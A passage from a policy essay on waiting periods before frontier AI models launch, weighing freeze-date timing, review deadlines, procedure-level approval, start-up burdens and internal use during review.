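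A waiting period might also stop companies from gaining by rushing, but not if it is a fixed wait that starts at filing. A developer that cuts its tests by ten business days would file, and therefore launch, two weeks earlier. It would lose this advantage if officials sent back inadequate filings, or if the wait started when the developer froze its release candidate. For example, if no model could launch within 35 days of the freeze, a developer that froze its candidate on 11 January could not launch before 15 February, however quickly it tested. Officials would need to verify the freeze date for this rule to work, but they would not need to approve the launch.

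Critics usually object that reviews will be slow, and the queueing example suggests this is a serious worry. Treating silence as consent caps the delay, but it can let a model through without a real review. A better version might let officials extend the deadline once, with written reasons, for a model whose results are close to a limit. Another option is to approve the company's procedures instead of each model. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the July FRONTIER bill for giving licensed organisations the job of assessing a developer's framework while leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. One assessment could then cover several launches, but it might miss something unexpected in a particular model.

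Large firms would probably cope better with a wait than start-ups, because they have other products to sell and staff to deal with officials. A start-up spending $10 million a month could use up that much during a 30-day review. Revenue and spending thresholds can exempt start-ups, which answers most of this objection, but a small company can sometimes build a dangerous model, and it could be exempt too.

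Longer hidden use is a harder problem to address, because the 28-day delay in the table could extend that use by 28 days. SAFE deals with this by testing before internal deployment, which slows the company's own research. Research would slow less if a developer could start limited internal use during the review, as long as it reported that use to the same officials.
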